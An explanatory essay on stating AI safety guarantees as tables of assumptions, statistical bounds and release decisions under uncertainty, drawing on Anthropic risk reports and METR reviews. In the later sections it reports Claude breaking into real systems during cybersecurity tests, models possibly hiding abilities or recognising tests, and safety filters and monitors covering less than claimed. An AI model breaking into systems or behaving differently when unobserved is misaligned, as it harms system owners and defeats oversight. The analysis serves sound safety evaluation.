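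A harmless request gets an answer from the same kind of stack only if every layer allows it. With a seventh safeguard added, the stack would be expected to refuse 81 of 100 harmless prompts if refusals were independent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards separately, at least one safeguard refused 60 of the prompts, so their refusals overlapped. But the assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some of the safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes what the others judge. The developer therefore has to test the layers in the order they will run, and test again after changing any of them.

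## Reporting a guarantee as a range of assumptions and bounds

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 randomly chosen requests through a model with all its safeguards on, and a judge flags 6 of the outputs as harmful. The developer has to show that at most 2% of responses in deployment will be harmful. The raw rate of 0.20% is a tenth of that limit, but reporting it alone would leave out every assumption needed to apply the test results to deployment. A table can show how the upper bound on the harmful rate rises as each assumption weakens.

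Experts also gave the judge 100 outputs they knew to be harmful, and it flagged 88. Each row below makes the same allowances as the row above it, plus one more.

| What the row allows for | Ceiling | Evidence that the allowance is large enough | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the sample, the judge and the match with users are all perfect | 0.20% | None | A second sample with a different result |
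| An unlucky sample | 0.39% | Random selection of unrelated requests | Many requests written from one template |
| A judge that misses up to 20% of harmful outputs | 0.49% | It caught 88 of 100 known cases | Six harmful outputs among the 2,994 it passed |
| Up to 1% of users' requests being unlike the tests and always causing harm | 1.49% | Three earlier releases, each below 1% | A labeled sample of real traffic with clearly more than 1.49% harmful |
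| Any requests at all from users | 100% | None needed | Nothing |

The 0.39% figure is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for 6 failures in 3,000 tests. Dividing it by 0.8 to allow for missed harms gives 0.49%, and 0.99 × 0.49% + 1% also allows for the unfamiliar requests. False alarms don't need a row because they can only make the upper bound too high.

Entries in the last column should be specific enough for someone to check. For example, experts could read the 2,994 outputs that the judge passed. If they found six harmful ones, the judge would have caught at most 6 of 12. A judge with an 80% detection rate would catch that few only about 2% of the time.

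The 100% row is the same in every such table, but leaving it out would suggest that 1.49% is the worst case. The two figures differ only because of an assumption about what users will ask, and the only evidence for that assumption is three earlier releases.

The 95% confidence covers only the chance of an unlucky sample. The ceilings of 0.39%, 0.49% and 1.49% all depend on one condition, that the judge would flag at most 0.39% of outputs in an unlimited number of tests. If that is true, each ceiling follows from the assumptions in its row, so the developer doesn't have to correct the confidence level for reporting several rows.

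### The frontier for a 2% limit

A reader might accept the 1.49% ceiling or might doubt that the judge detects 80% of harms and that only 1% of traffic is unfamiliar. Masten and Poirier describe their breakdown frontier as reversing the usual order of analysis, because it starts with a conclusion and finds the weakest assumptions that support it. If a is the detection rate and δ is the unknown share of traffic, the 2% claim holds as long as

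(1 − δ) × 0.39%/a + δ ≤ 2%.

The table gives the largest unknown share that satisfies this, along with two variations.

| Detection rate | Unknown share tolerated, 2% limit | Same limit, ignoring sampling error | Unknown share tolerated, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 1.3% | claim fails |
| 20% | almost none | 1.0% | claim fails |

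Replacing the judge with a perfect one would raise the tolerated share by only 0.1 percentage points, so this developer would gain more from finding out what users ask. Improving the judge matters much more when it detects only 20% or 30% of harms. If the unknown share is 1%, the 2% claim holds as long as the judge detects at least about 39% of harms.

Ignoring sampling error makes the claim look much safer than it is. At the raw rate of 0.20%, a judge with 20% detection appears to leave room for 1% of unknown traffic, but allowing for an unlucky sample leaves almost none. Masten and Poirier recommend a one-sided confidence band for this reason. About 95% of the time, every combination of assumptions below the band supports the conclusion. The frontier calculated from 0.39% is such a band.

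A limit of 0.3% has no frontier, because the ceiling is 0.39% even with a perfect judge and no unfamiliar traffic. The true rate might still be below 0.3%, but six flags in 3,000 tests can't support that claim.

### Dividing the 5% error allowance

The 0.49% ceiling assumes an 80% detection rate, which is an estimate. Catching 88 of 100 known cases gives a 95% lower limit of about 81% on that rate. This limit and the 95% ceiling on flags each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if the developer combines them, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

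The developer can keep the total chance of error within 5% by allowing 2.5% for each of the two limits, whether or not the errors are related. The lower limit on detection is then 80%, the upper limit on flags rises to 0.43%, and the upper limit on harm is 0.43%/0.80, or 0.54%. Adding the 1% of unknown traffic raises the limit on harm to 1.54%.

The split can be uneven. Six flags give a much noisier estimate than 88 successes in 100, so it helps to give the flags more of the allowance. Allowing 4% for the flags and 1% for the detection rate lowers the ceiling on harm from 0.54% to 0.52%. The developer has to choose the split in advance, since trying several and keeping the best would exceed the 5% allowance.

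The reader supplies the detection rate for the frontier, so the whole 5% can go to the flags, with no split. But a reader who uses the 88 of 100 to estimate where the judge lies on the frontier also has to allow for error in that second estimate.

### Choosing the assumptions before the results

A developer who sees the results first can usually find assumptions that give a passing result. Suppose the original plan allowed for 3% unknown traffic, which gives a ceiling of 3.5%. Cutting the allowance to 1.5% after the tests would lower the ceiling to 1.99%, just under the limit. A reviewer would see a result that barely passes, a parameter with no stated source, and either no plan or one dated after the tests. None of these proves misconduct, but a plan dated before the tests would show whether the allowance was changed.

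The developer also needs to fix the judge's settings in advance. Chen and colleagues' bounds apply to a "pre-specified" score. If a judge rates each output from 0 to 1, a developer could raise the cut-off until the judge flags only six outputs, but still quote the detection rate measured at the old cut-off. The ceiling would then be too low. A reviewer should check that the same judge, with the same prompt and cut-off, scored both the 3,000 test outputs and the 100 known cases.

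If the plan has to change for a good reason, such as a bug in the judge, the developer can report both the planned result and the revised one, and explain the change.

### Anchoring the parameters

The developer should base the 1% allowance for unknown traffic on observed data. After each earlier release, people could have labeled a random sample of real responses and compared the failure rate with the one from testing. If the rate was 0.3% in testing and 0.8% in real use, the difference is what unknown requests would add if they made up 0.5% of traffic and always caused harm. Lin and colleagues similarly inferred the strength of omitted variables from observed performance.

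In the example, three earlier releases had effective unknown shares of 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.9%, so the developer chose 1%. This is better than a guess, but the evidence is weak. If the new release is exchangeable with the others, its share has a 1 in 4 chance of exceeding all three. The 1% is not a 95% limit, so the report should include next to it the fact that the claim fails at 1.5%.

When a developer hasn't anchored a parameter, a reviewer typically finds a round number with no source. Sometimes the number has a source, but it concerns something too different from the system being assessed. For example, a record from three chatbots that only answered questions is weak evidence about an agent that can send emails.

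### Searching over many bounds

Suppose the developer tries ten judges, calculates a valid 95% ceiling from each, and reports the lowest. The lowest ceiling falls below the true rate if any of the ten does, which could happen up to half the time, or about 40% of the time if their errors are independent. The simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance by ten, leaving 0.5% for each judge. Six flags in 3,000 tests then give a ceiling of 0.52% on the flagged share instead of 0.39%.

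Alternatively, the developer can choose a judge using one batch of outputs and calculate the ceiling from another, in which case no correction is needed. Chen and colleagues' method includes a correction for multiple testing when the analyst searches for the vote pattern that gives the best bound. If a methods section mentions ten judges but the results cover only one, a reviewer may be looking at an uncorrected search.

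A very narrow range can also be a warning. Chen and colleagues show that when no failure rate fits both the judges' votes and their assumed accuracy, the data have refuted the assumed accuracy. As a developer combines more bounds, the range may shrink almost to nothing just before that happens, and a developer who stopped there would report the most precise result when the assumptions were closest to being refuted.

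### What goes in the headline

Many readers will see only the summary, so choosing which row of the table to put in it matters as much as the table itself. "Harmful in 0.2% of tests" is accurate, but readers will probably assume the figure also applies to real use. A fairer summary would be: "With 95% confidence, at most about 1.5% of responses will be harmful, if the judge catches at least 80% of harmful outputs and at most 1% of requests are unlike those we tested. The 2% limit is no longer guaranteed if more than about 1.5% of requests are unlike those we tested."

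A reviewer can compare the number in the press release with the table. If it matches only the row with the narrowest bound, and the other rows are in an appendix, the developer has reported the range where few readers will see it.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, every three to six months, a risk report that covers more than the model's own properties. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* clearly states what its conclusions depend on. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) divides the argument into eight numbered claims, several with numbered sub-claims, so a reader who doubts one step can find it and see where it fits. The section also lists limitations, including that models might be better at hiding their abilities, or might recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

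The claims use verbal probabilities, which makes it hard to find a breakdown point. One claim is that widespread, unknown, severe misalignment is "very unlikely". Its four sub-claims are weaker. Two lines of evidence make such misalignment "unlikely", and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Whether they add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 15%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and the probability before any evidence is 50%. Bayes' rule then gives a combined probability of about 1% if the four lines of evidence are independent, but the probability stays at about 15% if they all reflect the same underlying facts.

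The assumptions behind different pieces of evidence probably overlap. The absence of observed misalignment in earlier models is reassuring only if those models couldn't hide it, and much of the other evidence depends on the same assumption. A table could have one row for independent evidence and another for evidence that fails if models can hide misalignment.

The August report also covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw the private version and calculated that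 one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

With a figure of 1.97, an error of 1.5% would be enough to reverse the public statement that it was "less than two". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

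Whether such a threshold has been crossed can depend on its exact wording. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarizes the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to AI. Someone who reads only "twice as fast" could miss that expected progress also counts and that AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra interprets METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

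### A range from METR

METR's own estimate of the speed-up is closer to the kind of report recommended here. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark figures below come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, as reported in Brinsa and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

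| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Main analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval excludes 1.4, although METR got that figure from a reasonable alternative analysis. The interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

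Nobody has shown that a range over several analyses includes every value that fits the data, so it isn't an identified set. The figures from 1.1 to 2.9 are also separate estimates, each with its own sampling error. But METR says most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so a reader who saw only the 1.9 and its interval would be too confident.

METR was more critical of the February 2026 risk report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report doesn't adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Because the model had reached the top of the available tests, the finding about its abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had agreed and had been a random sample, up to 17% of the staff could have held a different view, by the formula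 for clean tests. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report after the review.

Sampling error is probably a smaller problem for such surveys than respondents all being wrong in the same direction. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's progress was about two times faster. Individual work and company-wide progress can speed up by different amounts, so one speed-up is a poor basis for estimating the other.

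### Safeguards and scans that covered less than expected

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7, discusses the risks of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, Anthropic added a changelog. One entry clarifies that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system. Another narrows the risks under discussion from all future alignment risks to failures similar to those already found in this model.

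Publishing these corrections is good practice because readers can see exactly how the claim shrank. But an attack on one layer doesn't show how often the full system would fail, so a table would need a separate row for the assumption that the rest of the monitoring works as intended.

A larger gap concerned filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that these filters didn't run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its February rating for the more familiar chemical and biological weapons.

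Developers can make the assumption "the filter runs on all traffic" true by design, so people may not think to check it. A row for it would have needed evidence, such as a comparison of the number of requests with the number of filter checks, which would probably have exposed the gap. The 2% claim in the earlier example allows for an unknown share of up to 1.5%, and 133 million exchanges exceeds that share for any service with fewer than about 8.9 billion exchanges in total. People paid to talk to a model are probably less dangerous than the public, but a guarantee that relies on this should state it.

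Searches for past incidents also have a detection rate. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. A fourth incident turned up among them in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

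Finding all four known incidents gives a rough check on the larger scan. If the four were a random sample, this result would support a detection rate of at least 47%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the scan could have missed about as many incidents as it found. The four are also poor test cases, because Anthropic knew about them before the scan and they all happened in evaluations built by the same partner. Hiding invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts would give a better estimate.

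A pass/fail verdict leaves even more unstated. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon marks both of its thresholds for automating machine-learning research as "CCL (critical capability level) not reached". A model just below a threshold would get the same verdict as one far below it. FutureSearch judges that Google is still well short of both thresholds, and puts the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at about 31%. The verdict would be much more informative if the model card also stated how far the model is from each threshold and how large an error would close that gap.

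### What the reviewers could see

The value of an outside review depends on the reviewers' access and on who controls publication. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and it describes itself as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing, and the conclusions didn't change before publication.

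The November assessment had much better access, including about fifteen interviews and unpublished data on benchmarks and computing power. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing evidence about a danger could make the danger worse. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR points out.

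METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. A developer can do the same in a table of assumptions. If the evidence for a row is secret, the developer can still state the assumption, the ceiling and what would refute it, and name whoever has checked the evidence. Readers can then see which ceilings they can check and which they have to take on trust.

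## Deciding when the bound is wide

A developer who has reported a range of failure rates still has to decide whether to release the model. Suppose the range is 0.2% to 2.5%, and the model does more good than harm only if the rate is below 1%. The range then seems useless, which was Cochran's complaint about worst-case bounds for surveys.

Manski replies that a decision doesn't require a point estimate. He criticizes philosophers and statisticians for assuming that a scientist must accept one hypothesis and reject the rest before anyone can act. A decision maker can instead list every value that fits the evidence and compare how each action would turn out for each one. A wide range isn't a problem if all of it lies on the same side of 1%. If the range crosses 1%, no action is best for every value, and Manski claims only that some ways of choosing are reasonable.

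### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose that releasing the model to everyone for six months is worth 1 − 100q, where q is the failure rate in deployment, and that withholding it is worth 0. A full release is then worth between −1.5 (if q is 2.5%) and 0.8 (if q is 0.2%). The developer can also release the model to a randomly chosen share s of users, which is worth s times as much as a full release.

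A developer following the maximin criterion chooses the action with the best worst case. Any release could do net harm and withholding can't, so the developer withholds the model.

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret is how far it falls short of the best action for the true failure rate. If q is 0.2%, the best action is a full release, and releasing to a share s of users has a regret of 0.8(1 − s). If q is 2.5%, the best action is to withhold, and the same release has a regret of 1.5s. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at s = 0.8/2.3, or about 35% of users.

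| Action | Value if q is 0.2% | Value if q is 2.5% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Release to 35% | 0.28 | −0.52 | 0.52 |
| Release to everyone | 0.80 | −1.50 | 1.50 |

Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, derives the general formula for the share of patients who should get a new drug instead of an established one. If the established drug is worth α and the new one is worth between L and U, with α in between, that share is (U − α)/(U − L).

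A Bayesian would give each failure rate a probability and act on the average. Someone who thinks q is 0.5% with 95% probability and 2.5% otherwise expects 0.6%, and would release to everyone. Someone who considers every rate in the range equally likely expects 1.35%, and would withhold. Neither would choose 35%, because the value of a release rises or falls in proportion to its size, though a Bayesian who particularly dislikes large losses might. The Bayesian answer is better if the probabilities are well founded, but here two people with the same data reach opposite decisions because their priors differ.

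Partial release isn't always possible. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, makes exceptions for large fixed costs and for ethical duties that don't depend on consequences. If the developer must release the model to everyone or no one, the minimax-regret choice is to withhold it, because withholding has a maximum regret of 0.8 and full release has a maximum regret of 1.5.

### How the answer depends on the stakes

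The 100 in 1 − 100q represents how bad a failure is compared with the benefit of a harmless model. The next table shows the effect of changing first that number and then the range.

| Range for q | Value of full release | Share released under minimax regret | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 2.5% | 1 − 20q | 100% | 0 |
| 0.2% to 2.5% | 1 − 50q | 78% | 0.20 |
| 0.2% to 2.5% | 1 − 200q | 13% | 0.52 |
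| 0.2% to 2.5% | 1 − 500q | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2% to 1.5% | 1 − 100q | 62% | 0.31 |
| 0.2% to 100% | 1 − 100q | 0.8% | 0.79 |

The choice of criterion affects the decision only when the stakes are intermediate. If failures are rude answers, the first row may apply, and even maximin leads to releasing the model to everyone. If failures are working instructions for a weapon, the stakes are probably far above those in the fourth row, and every criterion leads to withholding the model.

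The estimate of the stakes is also an assumption, and often a poorly supported one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or when nobody can quantify the harms. It adds that the alternatives, including methods that test a decision against many possible futures, are largely untested for frontier AI. A developer can at least vary the 100 and report where the decision changes.

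### What a narrower bound is worth

The range from 0.2% to 2.5% could come from the earlier example with 3,000 test requests, if the developer allows for 2% of users' requests being unlike the tests instead of 1%. The raw rate of 0.2% can serve as a rough floor if people confirm that the six flagged outputs were harmful. The developer can now compare how useful different kinds of evidence would be.

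| What the developer learns | Ceiling | Share released | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2.5% | 35% | 0.52 |
| The judge misses no harmful outputs | 2.4% | 37% | 0.51 |
| Unlimited tests give the same raw rate | 2.2% | 39% | 0.49 |
| At most 1% of requests are unlike the tests | 1.5% | 62% | 0.30 |
| At most 0.5% of requests are unlike the tests | 0.99% | 100% | 0 |

If a harmless model would be worth $100 million over the six months, a perfect judge would reduce the maximum regret by about $1 million, and the evidence in the last row would reduce it by $52 million. A developer can therefore use the width of a bound to decide which measurement to buy next. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) values information in the same way in a model of spending on safety research. For one spending rule, learning whether safety research also advances AI capabilities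 cuts the maximum regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether the research is unproductive doesn't reduce it.

The table shows what happens if each study goes well, which the developer can't know in advance. A more cautious method is to judge each study by its worst possible result. Suppose a study would show whether q is above or below 1.35%, the middle of the range. If q is above, the developer withholds the model and has no regret. If q is below, the maximum regret is 0.24. The study therefore cuts the maximum regret by at least 0.28. A study that showed only whether q is above 2% would guarantee a cut of just 0.08.

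A guarantee needs only a ceiling, but a release decision also depends on the floor. In the example, raising the floor from 0.2% to 0.8% would reduce the maximum regret to 0.18, while lowering the ceiling by the same amount, to 1.9%, would reduce it only to 0.42. Raising the floor helps more because it means that withholding the model would sacrifice little benefit.

### Learning from a partial release

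A partial release also produces evidence. In one of Manski's examples, patients on the established drug live an average of 3.5 of the next five years. Nothing is known about the new drug, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5 years. Under the formula, 30% of patients get the new drug. As each year's deaths narrow the range, that share changes to 28%, 35%, 50%, 98% and finally 100%. The share falls at first, even though the new drug is doing better than the old one, because the first deaths rule out the best case, in which everyone lives all five years.

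Evidence about a chatbot can arrive much faster. If experts read 1,000 randomly chosen responses to real users and find four or fewer harmful ones, the 95% ceiling is about 0.9%, and the developer can release the model to everyone. Collecting those responses doesn't require giving the model to 35% of users. Manski's rule does as well as it can for each successive group of patients, but he acknowledges that it may not be best for all the groups together. A developer who can learn within days therefore has good reason to start with far fewer than 35% of users. Those first users should be chosen at random, because volunteers may ask for different things.

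### Rules that block everything or excuse anything

Critics can fairly say that a wide enough bound supports whatever decision someone already wanted. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove several results that support this criticism. The paper studies rules for using noisy data to choose between a new policy and the status quo when even unlimited data might not show which is better.

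In this setting, maximin keeps the status quo regardless of the data, so a regulator who followed it would never need to look at test results. The new policy might be harmful however good the results are, so any rule that sometimes adopts it could do worse on average than keeping the status quo.

Ruling out bad rules doesn't help either. Statisticians normally discard a rule if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in some, but Montiel Olea and colleagues show that this test eliminates nothing here, not even a rule that releases models only after bad results. Minimax regret is more selective, but if the range is wide enough, infinitely many rules satisfy it, and they can recommend different actions for the same data. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that if regret is squared, the best rule always treats only a fraction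 of people, however narrow the range.

A developer could exploit this freedom by inflating the benefits. If the model might also speed up medical research, its best case could be worth 10 instead of 0.8, and the developer could then use minimax regret to justify releasing it to 87% of users without any new evidence about harm. As with other assumptions, the developer should fix the criterion and the stakes in advance, and a reviewer should ask for evidence of the benefits as well as the harms. When several rules achieve minimax regret, Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the one that randomizes least often.

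### Knowledge that a worst case discards

A worst-case analysis can also leave out things that people know. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss an American election poll from May 2024 in which fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Of those who did, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. With no assumption about everyone else, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%, and no one believes either end of that range.

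Dominitz and Manski describe the opposite mistakes of "incredible certitude," which leaves out values that could be true, and "nihilism," which includes values that credible knowledge rules out. They suggest that intelligence in decision making is largely the ability to avoid both, and they doubt that AI based on current machine learning will do this better than people. In the published research they looked at, machine-learning methods mostly filled in missing data by assuming they resemble the observed data, and none produced a range instead. Their paper is about how well a superintelligent system would handle missing data, and doesn't discuss whether anyone should release one.

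The charge of nihilism applies to the release example. The 2.5% ceiling assumes that every unfamiliar request leads to harm, but many will be harmless, such as requests for recipes in Swahili or questions about local bus routes. If at most a quarter of the unfamiliar requests lead to harm, the ceiling is just under 1%, and the developer can release the model to everyone. That assumption is much weaker than "users' requests are like the tests", and most people would probably accept it for ordinary users. It is less convincing if attackers send many of the unfamiliar requests, or if the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. The assumption is worth using even though it is unproven, but it should be stated openly in its own row of the table of assumptions, with its breakdown point of about 26%.

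### Regulators and thresholds

A regulator can't negotiate a separate value function with every company, and people need to know in advance what is legal. Other industries use numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

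A limit can be applied to a range if the rules specify which end to compare with it. With a limit of 1%, a range from 0.2% to 2.5% means the developer hasn't shown the model to be safe enough, but nobody has shown it to be too dangerous either. Two limits, as in the nuclear example, create a middle category in which the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin for uncertainty, which Ziosi and colleagues say developers often leave out. Comparing the upper end of the range with the limit builds in such a margin and gives a reason for its size.

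A limit on the whole service can also permit a partial release. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) suggests that splitting traffic at random between a risky model and a safer one might satisfy everyone's limits when neither model would alone. If the older model fails on at most 0.1% of requests, a service could send up to 37.5% of its traffic to the new model and keep the bound on its overall failure rate at 1%. A regulator who intends the limit to apply to each model should specify that in the rule.

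### When harm spreads beyond the users

The 35% answer assumes that releasing the model to fewer users reduces the harm proportionally. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives carbon emissions as a case where this fails, because emissions from anywhere affect the whole planet. A model that could help someone start an epidemic is similar. If a determined attacker will get access to any release, releasing to 35% of users could do all the harm of a full release but only 35% of the good. At a failure rate of 2.5%, the partial release would be worth 0.35 − 2.5 = −2.15, which is worse than releasing to everyone.

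In such cases, who gets access matters more than how many do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the release of AI that can attack computer systems as a game between attackers and defenders. Giving defenders access first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulated draws, depending on the AI model, with the highest figure for Claude Mythos Preview. A panel of language models supplied the simulation's estimates, so the percentages show how robust the result is to disagreement within the panel, but not to errors its members share.

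Manski also considers the objection that a partial release treats identical people differently. Everyone has the same chance of being chosen, as in a draft lottery or a random tax audit, but not the same result. This seems a minor problem for a chatbot that the remaining users will get a few weeks later. It is more serious if the people at risk aren't users and never had a chance to refuse.

### When a strong assumption is reasonable

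Developers can sometimes act on a strong assumption without much risk, especially if they can make it true by design. Dominitz and Manski criticize researchers for assuming that missing data resemble the rest, but they accept that assumption for an ideal randomized experiment because random assignment guarantees it. In real experiments, people drop out or ignore their instructions, so even assumptions meant to hold by design need checking, as the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters showed.

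Monitoring after release can also make a doubtful assumption acceptable. Suppose the value of a release builds up evenly over 26 weeks, and one week of real traffic is enough to show whether q is above 1%. If the developer releases the model to everyone and q turns out to be 2.5%, withdrawing it after one week limits the loss to 1.5/26, or about 0.06. Withholding a model with a failure rate of 0.2% for the whole six months would lose 0.8. A developer in this position can reasonably release the model on the favorable assumption and use the first week of traffic to check whether q is above 1%.

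That calculation works only if the developer can see failures and reverse them. If a model gives a wrong train time, the user misses the train and complains, and the developer can fix the model. A user who gets help with a poison won't report it, and withdrawing the model won't take the instructions back. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, however good the monitoring is, because other people will have copies.

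### Who should have to show that an assumption holds?

Manski observes that policy makers usually put the burden of proof on innovations, and he sees no intrinsic reason to consider adopting a bad innovation a worse error than rejecting a good one. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, he adds that deferring to the status quo can stop a society from ever learning what an innovation is worth. When a regulator rejects a drug, people stop using it and generate no more data about it, so a mistaken rejection is usually permanent, whereas some mistaken approvals are discovered later.

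This is a good argument for weighing both errors by their consequences, but it doesn't settle who should supply the evidence. For most assumptions about a language model, the developer should, because it has the logs, chooses the tests and profits from the release, while other people may bear much of the harm. Requiring the developer to supply the evidence also gives it a reason to investigate. If reviewers had to prove that more than 1% of requests are unlike the tests, the developer would do best not to check. When the developer has to show that the share is at most 1%, doing so lets it release the model in the example to 62% of users instead of 35%.

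A reviewer could abuse this rule by asking for one more study after every good result, so the reviewer should say in advance what evidence would be enough, such as 1,000 labeled responses with at most four harmful ones. For some assumptions, such as the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it, no evidence before launch can be enough. In that case, the developer can ask for a release small enough that a mistake would do little damage, and use it to collect the evidence. If even a small release could do large-scale, irreversible harm, the developer should withhold the model.
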